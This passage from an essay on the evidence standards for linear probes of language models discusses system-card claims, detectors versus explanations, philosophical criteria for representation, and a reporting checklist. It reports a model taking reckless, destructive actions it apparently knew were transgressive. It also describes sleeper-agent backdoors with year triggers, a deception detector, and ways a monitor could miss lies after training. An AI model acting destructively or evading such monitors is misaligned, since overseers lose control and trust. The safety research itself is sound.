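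To their credit, Boxo and colleagues give the scores by model size in the abstract, so a careful reader can see that "extremely high accuracy" overstates them. Someone who quotes only the sentence with that phrase will report a much stronger result than the scores support.

### A system card that says "aware"

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 is a report on the model's abilities and risks. In its summary, Anthropic writes that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that "interpretability analyses indicate that it is aware" that these actions are transgressive.

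This sentence shouldn't be cited as a probe result, because "interpretability analyses" could also mean interventions or features from a sparse autoencoder. But the same questions apply to any of these methods. How often did the signal also appear during harmless actions? Did it track whether an action was forbidden, or only words such as "delete" and "permission"? Did weakening it change what the model did? The word "aware" suggests favourable answers to all three. Even a short summary could include something like "A signal for rule-breaking was active in x% of destructive actions and y% of similar but permitted ones."

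The card for Claude Opus 4.6, also from 2026, has a section on inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness, which includes audits of the model's behaviour under steering. Unlike a probe score, such an experiment can provide evidence that the model uses a representation, but it needs the usual controls for steering. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, praises another card in the series for being honest about its limits but finds some verdicts more confident than the methods warrant. Its criticisms concern other methods, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

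### Detectors and explanations

How much evidence a probe needs depends on its purpose. If it serves as a detector, it has to predict the label reliably in the conditions where people will use it, whether or not the model uses the information. If it is meant to explain the model's behaviour, it also needs evidence that the model uses the information.

Ritchie and colleagues make a similar comparison with brain–machine interfaces, which decode brain activity to move a cursor or an artificial limb. Engineers judge these systems by how well they move the device. They don't need the decoder to resemble anything the brain does, or draw conclusions about brain function from the decoder's success.

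Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger switches on. For example, a model might behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gives 2024. The detector uses simple pairs of prompts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers "yes" and "no", and its direction is the difference between the average activations for the two answers. It identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

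MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the triggered and untriggered activations are so far apart that many directions would separate them. The success of this direction therefore doesn't show that it represents "danger" in the model. It can still be used to detect these triggers, but a model that learned to deceive in some other way might not have such an obvious gap between its activations.

Barez and colleagues conclude that probes are valuable for detection even without causal evidence. That seems right, but they also describe a safety filter's task as detecting "encoded deceptive intent". Separating triggered from untriggered prompts doesn't establish intent. They are more careful when they list uses for probes, accepting them for early detection and triage but not for evaluating whether a model is safe. A flag is therefore a good reason to look more closely, but the absence of flags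 is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Detectors and explanations need different evidence, so a monitor that has been tested thoroughly in its conditions of use doesn't need a causal test. If it catches most lies with few false alarms, it is useful even if no later layer uses the direction it measures. Causal tests also take time, and a null result is hard to interpret.

However, nobody can test every condition in advance, and knowing what a monitor detects makes it easier to predict where it will fail. Kumar's probes, which appear to detect the instruction to deceive, might well miss a lie that a model tells without one. Researchers can check for this without intervening on the model, by testing the probes on data where lies and instructions don't coincide. For a monitor, evidence about which correlates the probe detects is therefore usually more useful than evidence that the model uses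 the information.

Evidence that the model uses the information the monitor reads may matter more when the model changes. If the model doesn't need that information to lie, further training could remove it while the model continues to lie. Information that the model does need might be harder to remove, although it could still move into a form that the monitor can't read. Even when the model changes, regularly testing the monitor on new labelled lies is a more direct safeguard than evidence of use.

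The distinction between detection and explanation doesn't help if someone describes a detector's output as an explanation. A monitor's alert can appropriately read "The probe's score was above the threshold," but "The model intended to deceive the user" is an explanation and needs the evidence for one.

### Does decoding show representation?

Philosophers disagree about whether a system represents every property that can be decoded from it. Ritchie and colleagues reject the "decoder's dictum", the principle that decoding information from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They hold that a representation must carry information and play a role in the system because of that information.

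"Decoding the Brain" (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein) criticizes the "decoder's dictum", the idea that if information can be decoded from neural activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents it. The paper argues that the dictum is appealing because of linear classifiers. Brain areas plausibly read each other's signals through something like a weighted sum, so if a linear classifier can extract a property, it seems that the brain could too. The paper objects that linear classifiers are greedy, meaning they will use any difference between the classes, whether or not the brain uses it.

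The main example is V1, a visual area with columns of cells tuned to the orientation of edges. Classifiers can decode orientation from scans of V1, but the scans are too coarse to resolve the columns. Researchers still disagree about whether the classifiers use uneven sampling of the columns, biases in V1's map of the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the image. So even where the brain represents the property, the classifier may be using something else. In one study, classifiers decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion.

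Part of this argument is weaker for language models, because a probe reads the same activations that the next layer receives rather than a blurred measurement of them. But a probe, like a brain decoder, uses any information that predicts its labels, as the example of the reasoning probe showed, where the labels matched three benchmarks exactly. Experimenters can also edit a model's activations far more precisely than a person's brain activity, so they have less excuse for relying on decoding alone. *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* raises four further conceptual challenges to inferring representation from decoding.

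Informational theories of representation, which are more favourable to probes, hold that a state represents something by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that probe results would then be directly relevant, and that language models would face no special barrier to representing the world. But the simplest form of the theory is too permissive, because by Pimentel and colleagues' argument about information, even an untrained network would represent parts of speech.

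Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. A probe with a low enough loss on unseen examples shows this.
- **Use.** The model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

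Harding treats these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. The test for use is an edit, a, that makes the information harder to read but leaves everything else unchanged. If the model then does worse at its task, it was using the information. Because nobody knows how the later layers read an activation h, the edit has to satisfy

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

for every successful probe g that is a plausible stand-in for those layers, for example because it is linear and no larger than necessary. H is the entropy of the probe's output, so the edit must make all of these probes less certain.

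This condition has the same weakness as Canby and colleagues' completeness score, because a probe's predictions can remain confident after an edit has made them random. Measuring the accuracy of refitted probes would avoid this problem.

Harding includes misrepresentation because researchers want to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb, but this makes sense only if activations can misrepresent a part of speech. A natural test would be to shift the activation towards "noun" and see whether BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical.

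This criterion also allows a different reading of Lu's direction. The direction's tendency to follow the model's judgement is a failure in a detector of correct answers, but it is also what one would expect if the model represents correctness and sometimes gets it wrong. To support that reading, one would have to show that the model uses the direction when it judges an answer.

Harding, like Ritchie and colleagues, does not accept decoding alone as proof of representation. They differ more on what generalisation shows. Harding argues that a probe's success on unseen examples indicates a correlation that isn't merely coincidental and that a system could exploit. That holds for the inputs that make up the task, but a confound in the dataset also generalises to held-out examples. A low loss therefore doesn't show which of two correlated properties the activations represent.

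Other papers dispute the criteria themselves. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting claims less general. It also drops misrepresentation as a criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure by itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* also drops misrepresentation, which it considers redundant for its purposes. It keeps use and information (which it calls accuracy) and adds coherence and uniformity as requirements for beliefs.

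In an experimental report, it is usually enough to avoid the word "represents" or define it. Readers can test whether information is "decodable" or "used by the model" without first settling what a representation is.

### A reporting checklist

Belinkov recommends choosing controls to suit the goal and doesn't expect every study to run all of them. Barez and colleagues propose six standards for probing studies, which include control tasks, results across layers, and stability across random seeds and data splits. Readers also need to know how the score varies between conditions and which tests the researchers left out. A report should state:

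1. whether the probe is meant as a detector or as part of an explanation
2. the model, layer, token position and type of probe, and how the researchers chose them
3. how they split the data, and which conditions influenced the design
4. for each condition, the number of examples in each class, the score with its interval, and the baseline
5. the false positive rate at a stated threshold, including on honest examples that resemble the positives
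6. the score on a network with random weights, and on a control task if the inputs recur
7. which correlates they tested, and which they suspect but did not test
8. which conditions failed, which they dropped and why, and which they did not test
9. the intervention, its controls and its effect on the output, or "use not tested"
10. the strongest claim that the evidence supports, in the same sentence as its conditions
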